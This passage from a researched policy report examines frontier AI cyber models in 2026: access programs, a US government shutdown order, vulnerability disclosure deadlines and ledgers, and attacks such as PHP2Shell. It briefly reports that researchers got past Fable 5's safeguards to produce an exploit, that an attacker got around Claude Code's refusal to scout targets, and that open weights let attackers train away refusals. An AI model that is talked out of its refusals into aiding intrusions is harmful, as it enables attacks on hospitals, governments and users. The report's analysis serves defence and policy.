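| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic, three tiers from October) | Verified individuals and organizations; organizations only for the upper two tiers | Defensive work in the lowest tier; authorized attacks in the upper two | Customers |
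| Daybreak (OpenAI) | Verified defenders, in about 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces by September | "Blue" for common defensive work; "Red" for tasks such as authorized test attacks | Customers, with $1 billion in subsidies |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, August) | Selected security partners for two weeks, then everyone | Use in controlled settings, then anything | Users pay for computing once they download the model |

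Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes checks that vary by access tier. An independent researcher can apply for the lowest tier with a paid account and a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. The highest tier is for testing attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers. It allows 25 users per organization by default, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Every tier bans extortion and physical damage.

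OpenAI announced its $1 billion in September, on the day it released GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the $1 billion consists of credits, access and training, not cash. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) sets a six-month target for using it and gives priority to groups such as water utilities, local governments and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. OpenAI says verified American government bodies can also buy Blue at half price but pay the standard price for Red.

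A small hospital may have nobody who can use such a model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how approved security firms, including Accenture, IBM and Cisco, use the models on behalf of customers, who never get direct access. The hospital can get the results this way if it can afford to hire one of these firms.

Google was a launch partner in Glasswing. It also has its own agent, Big Sleep, which found flaws in SQLite that SQLite's developers could fix without access to any model.

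Z.ai's partner period was by far the shortest, at two weeks. That was enough time for partners to test the model, but far too short for users to install fixes for the flaws it found. Axios reported that the company also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. On August 18, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 flaws found with its models in 269 open-source projects, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Clouditera Security had submitted 56% of them and a laboratory at Tsinghua University another 325. Only 53 were public, and the rest were still under embargo.

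### Who got in, and when

The first Glasswing partners were some of the world's largest technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software got access. Hospitals, water companies and power companies were mostly absent.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the new group included power, water and healthcare organizations, and that many members were vendors whose code other organizations use. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*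 (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying by organizations seeking access.

The second group had much less time than the first. It got access at most 87 days before the GLM-5.3 weights came out, while the fictional Paperbox needed 130 days to patch. Anthropic had expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai had a model comparable at exploit building in less than three months, though one company alone does not prove the forecast wrong.

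Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing the first few hundred members by how many people an attack could affect is sensible, because one fix at a large vendor protects many customers, but it favors large companies and large countries. A power company that serves ten million people would be unlikely to qualify on that basis, even if it were the only one in its country. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. The program has about 200 members, which is at most about 0.1% of that number.

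Small maintainers mostly received vulnerability reports before they got access to the model. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organizations at launch and let maintainers apply for access. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The credits help volunteers run the model but do not pay them for the time they spend reading its output.

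Anthropic also deliberately excluded America's rivals. When it launched Glasswing, it argued that the United States and its allies had to keep a decisive lead in AI, partly because of these cyber abilities.

### The Commerce Department's order of June 12

For a few weeks in June, the American government excluded most allies as well. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

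Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

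Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that demonstrated an exploit.

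Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor failure because Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic wanted to redeploy its product, but it named the models, so others could have repeated the test. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before release.

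In a letter on June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also let the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic use the model. More than 100 companies and institutions had access, according to a source in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026). They were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

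The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to new models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. International partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

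The order did not apply to Anthropic's older models, so Glasswing partners could presumably keep working with Mythos Preview. Nobody has shown that any particular system went unpatched because of the shutdown. The clearest harm was to planning, because a foreign hospital supplier now knows that it can lose access on a Friday evening over a report it has never seen. The order also did not restrict Chinese models, and Z.ai released the GLM-5.2 weights four days later.

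### Narrow or wide access

The case for giving a model to only a few defenders depends on their fixes protecting everyone else too. When Microsoft fixes Windows, every hospital that installs the update benefits, even if it isn't part of Glasswing. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software used on billions of devices. The flaw could have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The public fix protects anyone who installs it, including users in Russia and China, so a country that uses its lead for defense cannot keep all the benefits for itself.

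More searchers would also do little for volunteer projects that already have more reports than they can handle. The risk of the model leaking also grows quickly as users are added. If every partner had an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of losing control of its access, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. In May, Anthropic argued that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public.

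But spillovers only protect people who update their software. Chainguard, a security vendor and Glasswing member, has collected more than 40,000 findings from AI models and reports in The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) that a large share of what the models find affects only old versions. Maintainers had sometimes fixed those flaws years earlier without requesting a CVE number, so security scanners do not warn people still running the old code.

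A fix to shared code cannot repair a hospital's in-house billing program or a badly configured network either. No outside maintainer will check those for flaws, so the hospital or a firm working for it needs a capable model to do so.

Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* makes the strongest case against narrow access. Hackers who used closed American models had to set up fake accounts, and the developer's logs could later expose their methods and targets. But they could run GLM-5.2 privately on eight high-end chips and train away any refusals. Meanwhile, defenders had just lost access to Mythos 5, which ran on Anthropic's servers under constant monitoring. Saxe wants governments and developers to focus on getting the best models to defenders and security vendors, even if attackers sometimes get access too.

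Saxe is right that the two sides faced very different restrictions. But in June the open model could not yet replace the restricted one, since GLM-5.2 was far behind even Mythos Preview at building exploits. Restricting access therefore still denied attackers some capability in June, but much less after GLM-5.3 came out in August. Saxe also says that defenders fix AI-discovered bugs far faster than attackers exploit new zero-days. Even if that is true, the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard suggest that most open-source projects do not fix bugs that quickly.

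Others object to a few companies choosing who gets protected. OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", according to CyberScoop, but OpenAI also vets its users and profits from having more of them. An open-source security researcher told Axios that defenders without the latest American models would have fewer ways to anticipate what attackers could soon do.

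The two sides are partly talking about different software. For widely shared code, a few well-chosen partners can protect billions of people, and maintainers most need help with repairs. For software that organizations write or configure themselves, wide access matters more. Anthropic and OpenAI both widened access between April and October, but vetting still takes time. In the autumn, Anthropic aimed to decide within two weeks on applications from teams that test systems by attacking them, but high demand was slowing the reviews.

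## AI developers as keepers of unpatched flaws

Intelligence services and the brokers who sell to them used to hold most of the large stocks of secret software flaws. A developer that scans the world's software now builds up a similar stock while trying to get the flaws fixed. By November, Anthropic had reported about 4,460 flaws that maintainers had not yet patched. Its dashboard lists 7,349 findings that it has reported or plans to report, about 2,260 more than it had reported by then. Some of the extra entries are duplicates or withdrawn findings. Maintainers do not yet know about the rest because the people who check and report findings can't keep up.

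The companies' own policies govern most of what happens to these lists, and the companies can change those policies at will. OpenAI states that its policy creates no contract and gives nobody any rights.

### From discovery to publication

Each company first checks that a flaw is real. At OpenAI, a security engineer reviews every finding from an automated system before the report goes out. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes its reports as "generally" confirmed by a human researcher. But Anthropic sent most of the reports on its dashboard without the outside firms' check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for the raw findings.

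Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic's new deadlines do not cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from its free scanning service, and that Anthropic has not said which deadline those findings follow.

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, long gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a vendor met that deadline, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* was to wait 30 days after the fix before publishing the details. In November 2026, Google and Anthropic announced within three days of each other that they would shorten their deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the 90-day window was based on the assumption that a flaw would stay private for months, but the company increasingly sees others find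 the same flaws independently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline at the end of 2026 | 90 days | None | 90 days |
| Planned deadline | 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, from January 1, 2027 | None | 60 days from February 2, 2027; 30 days from January 3, 2028 |
| If the maintainer needs longer | 14 more days on request, if work is progressing | OpenAI decides | Publication anyway, with rare exceptions |
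| If the maintainer does not answer | Outside coordinator after 15 days (30 until January), then publication at the deadline | OpenAI may publish, or tell a government body | Publication at the deadline |
| If attackers are using the flaw | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | OpenAI may publish | 7 days |
| Full details after a fix | 30 days later (45 until January) | Usually when the maintainer agrees | At the deadline, whenever the fix came out |

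Project Zero's new rule is the simplest. It publishes a flaw's details on day 90, whether the vendor fixed the flaw on day 47 or day 83. The old rule published them 30 days after the fix, which would have been day 77 or day 113. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that the extra 30 days had become pointless, because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. A fixed date also saves Google from arguing with vendors over whether a flaw has really been fixed. Its researchers now find several flaws a week in programs where they used to find a few a year.

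A 30-day deadline would have been too short for the fictional Paperbox. The researcher reported its flaw on day 4, and the maintainers released the fix on day 38. Under Project Zero's 2028 rule, the details would come out on day 34, before any user could install the fix. With an extension, Anthropic could wait for the release and then hold back the full details until day 68, but most machines would not have the fix until day 130.

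The vendors Google consulted warned that an immediate change would give attackers the details of unfixed flaws. They also thought companies might fix the flaws Google reported before more dangerous ones, or stop trying to meet deadlines they were bound to miss. Google responded by phasing the change in over 14 months. Anthropic gave about six weeks' notice, but it promises to negotiate a timeline for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

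Anthropic has not kept to its existing deadline either. In June, VulnCheck counted 10 findings that had gone unpublished for more than 90 days, and 168 more were due to pass that mark within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it was still holding overdue reports of serious flaws and gave the maintainers another 30 days. The delay may well have protected users, but it also means outsiders can't rely on the published deadline to predict when they will learn of a flaw.

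OpenAI avoids this problem by not committing to a disclosure deadline. It usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, so volunteers don't have to patch by a fixed date, but a slow vendor can keep its customers uninformed for as long as OpenAI tolerates the delay. Less is public about Z.ai's rules, but its register showed in August that it also kept most of its findings under embargo.

### Proof without details

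Anthropic publishes evidence that it knew of a flaw without revealing the flaw. It writes a standard document that lists the project, the location of the mistake, the steps to reproduce it and other details, then runs the document through a hash function. The function turns any document into a short string of characters called a hash. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from its hash, and changing even one letter of the document produces a completely different hash.

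Anthropic at first lists only a document's hash and a date. After telling the maintainer about the flaw, it adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, it normally publishes the document, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that Anthropic has not changed the text.

The hash proves only part of what a suspicious outsider would want to know. Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the hash appeared in public, so outsiders would need an old copy of the ledger to confirm the timing. More importantly, the ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. A company that kept a flaw for its own use, or for a government's, could leave it out of the ledger.

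Google reveals more about unpatched flaws, and does so sooner. Since July 2025, Project Zero has named the vendor, the product and the publication deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) announced that Google's AI agent Big Sleep would try this too. The aim is to warn companies that build the affected code into their own products, which publishing a hash cannot do.

Willis argued that these notices would not help attackers because they contain no technical details. This argument was more convincing before AI agents could build exploits from small public clues, a change that InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes. A product name is a weak clue for something as large as Windows, but it may be enough for a small program that an agent can read in full.

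### Theft, misuse and leaks

A thief who copied a developer's list would get thousands of flaws without searching for them, often with instructions for triggering them. Shorter disclosure deadlines shrink the list. A developer that reports 20 flaws a day holds 1,800 at any time if it keeps each one private for 90 days, and 600 if it keeps each one private for 30. But if maintainers do not patch any faster, a shorter deadline makes most of the list public while the flaws can still be exploited.

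AI developers have published few safeguards against theft of the unpatched flaws they hold. OpenAI handles its reports through a restricted mailing list. Anthropic's policy covers its dealings with maintainers but does not describe how the company stores its list of flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a large cleanup of the company's own systems, but readers cannot judge the list's safety from the number of repairs, because a thief needs only one remaining weakness. The outside firms that check Anthropic's findings also see the flaws they work on, so Anthropic's own security cannot protect the whole list.

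Restricting access also helps against dishonest staff, but an employee who needs the list for work can still copy a flaw and sell it. At OpenAI, a program manager keeps records of disclosures, and a second engineer reviews each flaw that an engineer finds. The review is meant to catch errors, and the policy doesn't describe any monitoring for copying or sale. Anthropic's ledger could help investigators if a flaw were used in an attack. The published document would show that Anthropic had known of the flaw, which would give investigators a reason to check who had access.

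Developers may also learn about flaws their customers find, if they keep records of the customers' sessions. A company that deletes those records cannot leak them, but it has less evidence for catching hackers among its users. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system meant to avoid this tradeoff by monitoring for misuse automatically while retaining no data.

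Leaks become harder to prevent when many organizations have to prepare for a fix. Zorz explains that under the plan OpenAI drew up after the PHP leak, whether an organization gets advance notice would depend on whom it protects, how much time it needs and whether it can handle sensitive information. Each organization would get only the information its job requires. A hosting company, for example, might need a way to block the attack but not a working exploit. The plan is still a proposal, and OpenAI has asked maintainers and others how to weigh early warnings against the risk of leaks.

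Project Glasswing showed the harm of too much secrecy. Its partners signed confidentiality agreements that limited what they could tell others about their findings. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop anyone from warning others of urgent cyber risks, according to Quartz. Anthropic loosened the terms that month. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that partners had asked for the agreements, Tech Brew reports. Both accounts are plausible, since a company has good reasons to hide its unpatched flaws even though its customers have equally good reasons to want to know about them.

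### Flaws in a rival's product

A company that finds a flaw in a competitor's software may be tempted to publish early to embarrass the competitor, or to fix its own systems first and report late. In 2015, Google's Project Zero published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after both companies missed the 90-day deadline. Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment, according to Tech Brew. Google then added a 14-day grace period, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). The new policy removes that grace period.

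A rigid deadline can hurt a rival's customers, but it also makes favoritism harder because it applies to everyone equally. OpenAI's policy gives the company much more discretion over whose flaws to publish and when. Under the policy, OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected software itself and, if so, alerts the relevant teams. This is sensible self-defense, but it gives OpenAI a head start on every flaw it finds, including over competitors that run the same software.

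Anthropic's policy allows it to research closed-source software only with authorization, so a competitor's private code should be off-limits unless the competitor agrees. The company also usually accepts the maintainer's judgment of how serious a flaw is. Neither rule would stop it from searching a competitor's open-source tools more thoroughly than its own. The published policies include no separate procedure for competitors' products, such as handing the case to a neutral party.

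### What governments hear, and when

OpenAI's policy allows it to tell the US cybersecurity agency CISA, or similar bodies at home and abroad, about a flaw without the maintainer's consent. It can do so "in addition to, or instead of" telling the maintainer. There are good defensive reasons for this, because national response teams can warn large numbers of users. But if OpenAI told an agency instead of the maintainer, a government could know about a flaw before the people able to fix it.

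The best-documented briefing so far concerned flaws in PHP. OpenAI and its partners informed CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's Super Intelligence Force and international partners. The Washington Examiner reported that President Trump announced the Force on October 4 and put the director of national intelligence in charge. The PHP fixes came out on October 21. If OpenAI followed the order in its plan, a task force led by an intelligence official knew of two critical, unpatched flaws for up to 17 days. There is no public evidence that anyone used them for spying, and officials had an obvious need to protect government websites.

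Other governments have pressed for information too. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators wanted the findings to reach beyond the Glasswing partners, and names the Bank of England and the European Central Bank among those monitoring the model. It also reports that the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the US government. A government with its own access to the model can compile its own list of flaws and has less need to ask for the developer's.

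A government's request to keep a flaw secret would be harder to detect than a request for early notice. Anthropic's policy lets it delay disclosure for a "compelling security-related reason", and OpenAI sets no deadline for disclosure. Neither company promises to refuse if a government asks for a delay. Project Zero's public countdown offers more protection because everyone can see when a promised report fails to appear, but this works only once the company has announced the flaw. No AI developer is publicly known to have kept quiet about a flaw at a government's request, but this is weak reassurance because such a request would probably be secret.

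### Proposals for outside custody

In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house to collect findings on software flaws from government and industry, rank them and coordinate repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that CISA and the Treasury and Defense departments take part, along with unnamed open-source groups and infrastructure companies. It also reports that Anthropic was expected to join and had promised federal officials advance access to threat intelligence.

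A clearing house could spot duplicate reports and tell maintainers which flaws to fix first, but it cannot order anyone to fix them. At launch, the administration had not said who would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts found the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations set priorities. The Defense Department's involvement is also a problem for foreign companies, because the US military conducts cyberattacks. Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argues that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep for such attacks, because AI is finding so many.

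Government help is less sensitive with the public CVE catalog, which is meant for flaws that defenders need to know about. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill that would put the catalog under CISA by law and create a 15-member board to set its priorities. The amendment would make the catalog's funding and management more stable, but it would not give anyone oversight of the flaws that developers have yet to disclose.

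Escrow would address that gap more directly. A developer would deposit each finding with an outside trustee, who would release it on a fixed date unless the developer and the maintainer both showed good reason to wait. To limit the danger of a leak, the developer could encrypt the report and divide the key among five trustees so that any three could open it. If each trustee had an independent 1% chance of losing its part, the chance of three or more losing theirs would be about 0.001%. Escrow would make it harder for the developer to conceal a flaw it had deposited. It would not protect the developer's own copy from theft, and the developer could still decline to deposit a flaw it wanted to keep. The published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not provide for escrow.

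An independent auditor could look for those missing deposits by comparing a company's scanning records with its public ledger. VulnCheck has shown that an outsider can learn a lot from the ledger alone, but it could not see flaws that Anthropic had never listed. The auditor would need access to the company's most sensitive records, which adds another place they could leak from, and could still miss unrecorded scans. Checking only a random sample would limit the exposure. If a company had left 5% of its confirmed flaws off the ledger, a random sample of 60 confirmed flaws would include at least one unlisted flaw about 95% of the time.

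A law could make some of the voluntary promises binding. Gottheimer asked OpenAI and other competitors to also let their partners share urgent warnings, but a letter from one member of Congress cannot compel them. The law could require a developer to notify the software's maker within a set number of days and forbid contracts that block warnings. It would need exceptions for maintainers who already have too many reports, and those exceptions could give developers back much of the discretion the law was meant to remove. A duty to notify the government first would be more dangerous, because it would give officials unpatched flaws that they might prefer to keep.

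OpenAI has raised the more radical possibility of constantly scanning the whole internet for vulnerable sites and either alerting their owners or patching the sites directly. It has also asked whether governments and operators should be able to exploit a flaw to repair machines they own or manage but can no longer log in to. Such patching could reach old systems that nobody updates. But an automatic patching service would need to be able to change software on a vast number of other people's machines, and anyone who took over the service could attack them all.

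## Attacks recorded since the strongest models appeared

Investigators have caught attackers using AI against government agencies, and Google has reported a zero-day exploit built by an AI model. Most security firms saw break-ins rise sharply in October 2026. It is much less clear how much of that rise AI caused, or whether the late-August release of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 contributed.

### Attackers caught using AI

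In November 2025, five months before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which an AI agent reportedly did most of the work, from scouting the targets to copying their data. A Chinese state-sponsored group was probably responsible, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude, so the company could study their requests. Those requests are strong evidence that the attackers used AI, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic's account of how much the agent did by itself.

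A single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 with help from ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The attacker used them to develop exploits faster and to survey hundreds of servers. Claude Code at first refused to scout the targets, but the attacker got around the refusal and was running a live attack within 40 minutes. The attacker still directed every stage, and CSIS considers this case more typical than the one Anthropic disclosed. CSIS expects moderately skilled groups to gain most from AI, because they can check a model's work but previously lacked the staff to attack many targets quickly.

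In May 2026, Google's threat analysts reported that a criminal had used a frontier model to find a way past two-factor authentication, which adds a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, after the password. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* calls this the first known case of an AI finding a zero-day and building an exploit that somebody then used. The article does not explain how Google knew that a model had done the work, and it names no victims. Bypassing the second check usually helps only an attacker who already has the password, so the exploit was probably one part of a larger break-in.

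Totals are less informative than these cases. CSIS cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by "AI-enabled" adversaries rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. The count of such attacks would rise even if the total number of attacks stayed the same, because existing groups are adopting AI.

### PHP2Shell

The two PHP flaws fixed on October 21, which researchers named PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Two teams found them with AI, one from Calif, a Californian company working in OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, and the other from Wiz, which Google owns. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, names the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. A security audit in 2024 had already found one of the flaws, but PHP's developers set it aside because they could not agree on a fix and nobody could see how to exploit it. AI's main contribution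 for that flaw was showing that it could be exploited.

On October 20, before the fix was released, a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' CVE numbers and the planned release date. The security company watchTowr confirmed that the leak was genuine, and PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day. *PHP2Shell* (2026), an article on the separate news site The Hacker News, points out that the post did not explain how the flaws worked. But the PHP Foundation later complained about two leaks that revealed more. Calif had released a video of its exploit, and the security vendor Chainguard had published fixes about six hours early.

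Some attackers started before the fixes were released. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17, three days before the forum post. Word may have spread from the organizations that were secretly preparing fixes, or someone may have found the flaws independently. The security company OffSeq, which runs decoy servers to record attacks, saw its first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix (*PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026). Nobody could break into the decoys, so they can only record attempts.

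Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions by the following day. By October 22, however, German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed. The vice president of Germany's cyber agency had expected attackers to move much faster (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*).

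A week later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) described the first confirmed damage. The security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks, and another company, Dream, had found 24 compromised firewalls, which filter traffic into a network. The attacker Dream tracked had started from a list of about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed it to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. On 22 of the 24, the attacker only left a way to get back in. The other two appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government, from which the attacker took passwords, private keys and a network map.

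Dream found that the attacker had installed Claude Code and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. This shows that the attacker had AI tools, but not which parts of the attack depended on them. Dream counted the Chinese models, along with the attacker's language and other tools, as evidence that the attacker was Chinese. The models are the weakest evidence of the three, because people anywhere can use them.

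About 30 successful break-ins are known. The security company Mallory counted some 884,000 servers that reported a PHP version too old to get an official fix. Even if the true number of break-ins were a hundred times higher, it would equal only about 0.3% of those servers. Attackers have to adapt the exploit to each kind of target, and this difficulty probably protected far more of the servers than patching did.

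Precautions caused much of the early disruption. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, and the Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments took down some of their websites, according to Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026).

### GitLab, and the time from disclosure to attack

Companies use GitLab to store and manage their source code, so an attacker who gets in may be able to steal or alter their software. In October, GitLab fixed two flaws with the maximum severity rating of 10.0. The second affected every version since 2014. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) credits a researcher called joaxcar with finding it and mentions no use of AI. Joaxcar had reported four such flaws in a month. Silcock's list for the same week also includes a bug in musl, a library used by many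 Linux programs, and some Linux flaws that somebody posted in the wrong group chat.

| Flaws | AI finder | Attacks | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, August (one flaw) | Not known | Shortly after disclosure | Not known |
| GitLab, September (one flaw) | Not known | One day after disclosure | Not known |
| GitLab, October (two flaws rated 10.0) | None reported | None reported by October 22 | None reported |
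| PHP2Shell, October (two flaws) | GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon | Attempts from four days before the fix | At least six break-ins, plus 24 firewalls |

The August flaw let attackers change or delete public projects (Arghire, *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*, 2026). The September flaw let them read any file on the server (Arghire, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, 2026). In both cases, an administrator who patched within two days could still have been attacked first.

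The first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell came four days before the fix, but the earliest break-ins with a known date came on October 23 and 24, two or three days after it. The date of the first attack therefore moves by nearly a week depending on whether failed attempts count. News reports favor flaws that attackers use quickly, so cases like these can't show how soon attacks come on average. The 20-hour average from Zero Day Clock has a similar bias.

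### How many more break-ins?

Reuters asked 16 security, technology and insurance companies about breaches in October. Many estimated that breaches had risen by 30% to 100%, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Cisco handled more than double its average for the year, and Kroll had 72% more incidents than in October 2025. The Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June.

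Sophos and Huntress, however, reported no increase in incidents over the previous October. Rapid7 had 41% more incidents, but the number of severe ones stayed level. One of its vice presidents doubted that attackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. If Rapid7's experience is typical, attackers mostly gained the ability to carry out more low-level break-ins.

Requests for help are a poor measure of break-ins. GuidePoint received five times as many calls from its regular customers, but some of them may have only wanted their systems checked after reading about PHP. Victims also call another firm when one turns them away, so a single break-in can produce several requests. If 100 victims normally call one firm each, but later call three each because the first two are full, firms will record 300 requests for 100 break-ins.

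EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026) notes that the companies' accounts do not show that AI caused the increase. Attackers had a large supply of newly published flaws that autumn and could have used many of them without AI.

### Binance and the government breaches

On October 29, thieves stole about $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean state hacking group, and North Korea denied it. According to Binance, the operation took months and began with fake job interviews and tampered programming tools. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, found "no public evidence" that the thieves had used AI to break in. A month after the theft, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said the thieves had used AI to analyze some of the company's source code, which cut months of work to a day. Zhao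 also said the theft "could have been prevented".

Several governments have since blamed AI for attacks on their networks. Canada announced on November 30 that it had detected intruders who seemed to be using AI tools. The breach affected about 125,000 documents, according to SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026). Britain's prime minister said AI tools had enabled an attack that forced some welfare and pension services offline in late November. The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on October 22, shut down several applications, and had restored most of them by November 19. ABC News' *Carney says data compromised in Canadian cyberattack* (2026) reports all three cases. Canada has not linked its breach to the other two attacks. EconoTimes reports that Switzerland has confirmed five attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded.

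These statements are weaker evidence of AI use than Anthropic's disclosure or the files Dream recovered. The officials did not explain how they could tell that the attackers had used AI. Victims also have a reason to blame AI, because a new kind of threat is less embarrassing than an old, unpatched server. CrowdStrike has tracked a campaign against more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries, and EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) includes it among AI intrusions. Technical reports on such campaigns should eventually be more useful than press conferences.

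### Did GLM-5.3 bring disaster?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it warned that the effects on economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such a model spread. Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. These predictions got a partial test once anyone could download GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits.

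Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the warnings had failed that test. Lambert had already criticized them in April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, while accepting that attacks on digital infrastructure were a more tangible danger than earlier worries about open models. In early October, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence of much change more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. Lambert even argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had come out as an open-weight model in April, and that the resulting increase in attacks would have been an acceleration of the existing trend.

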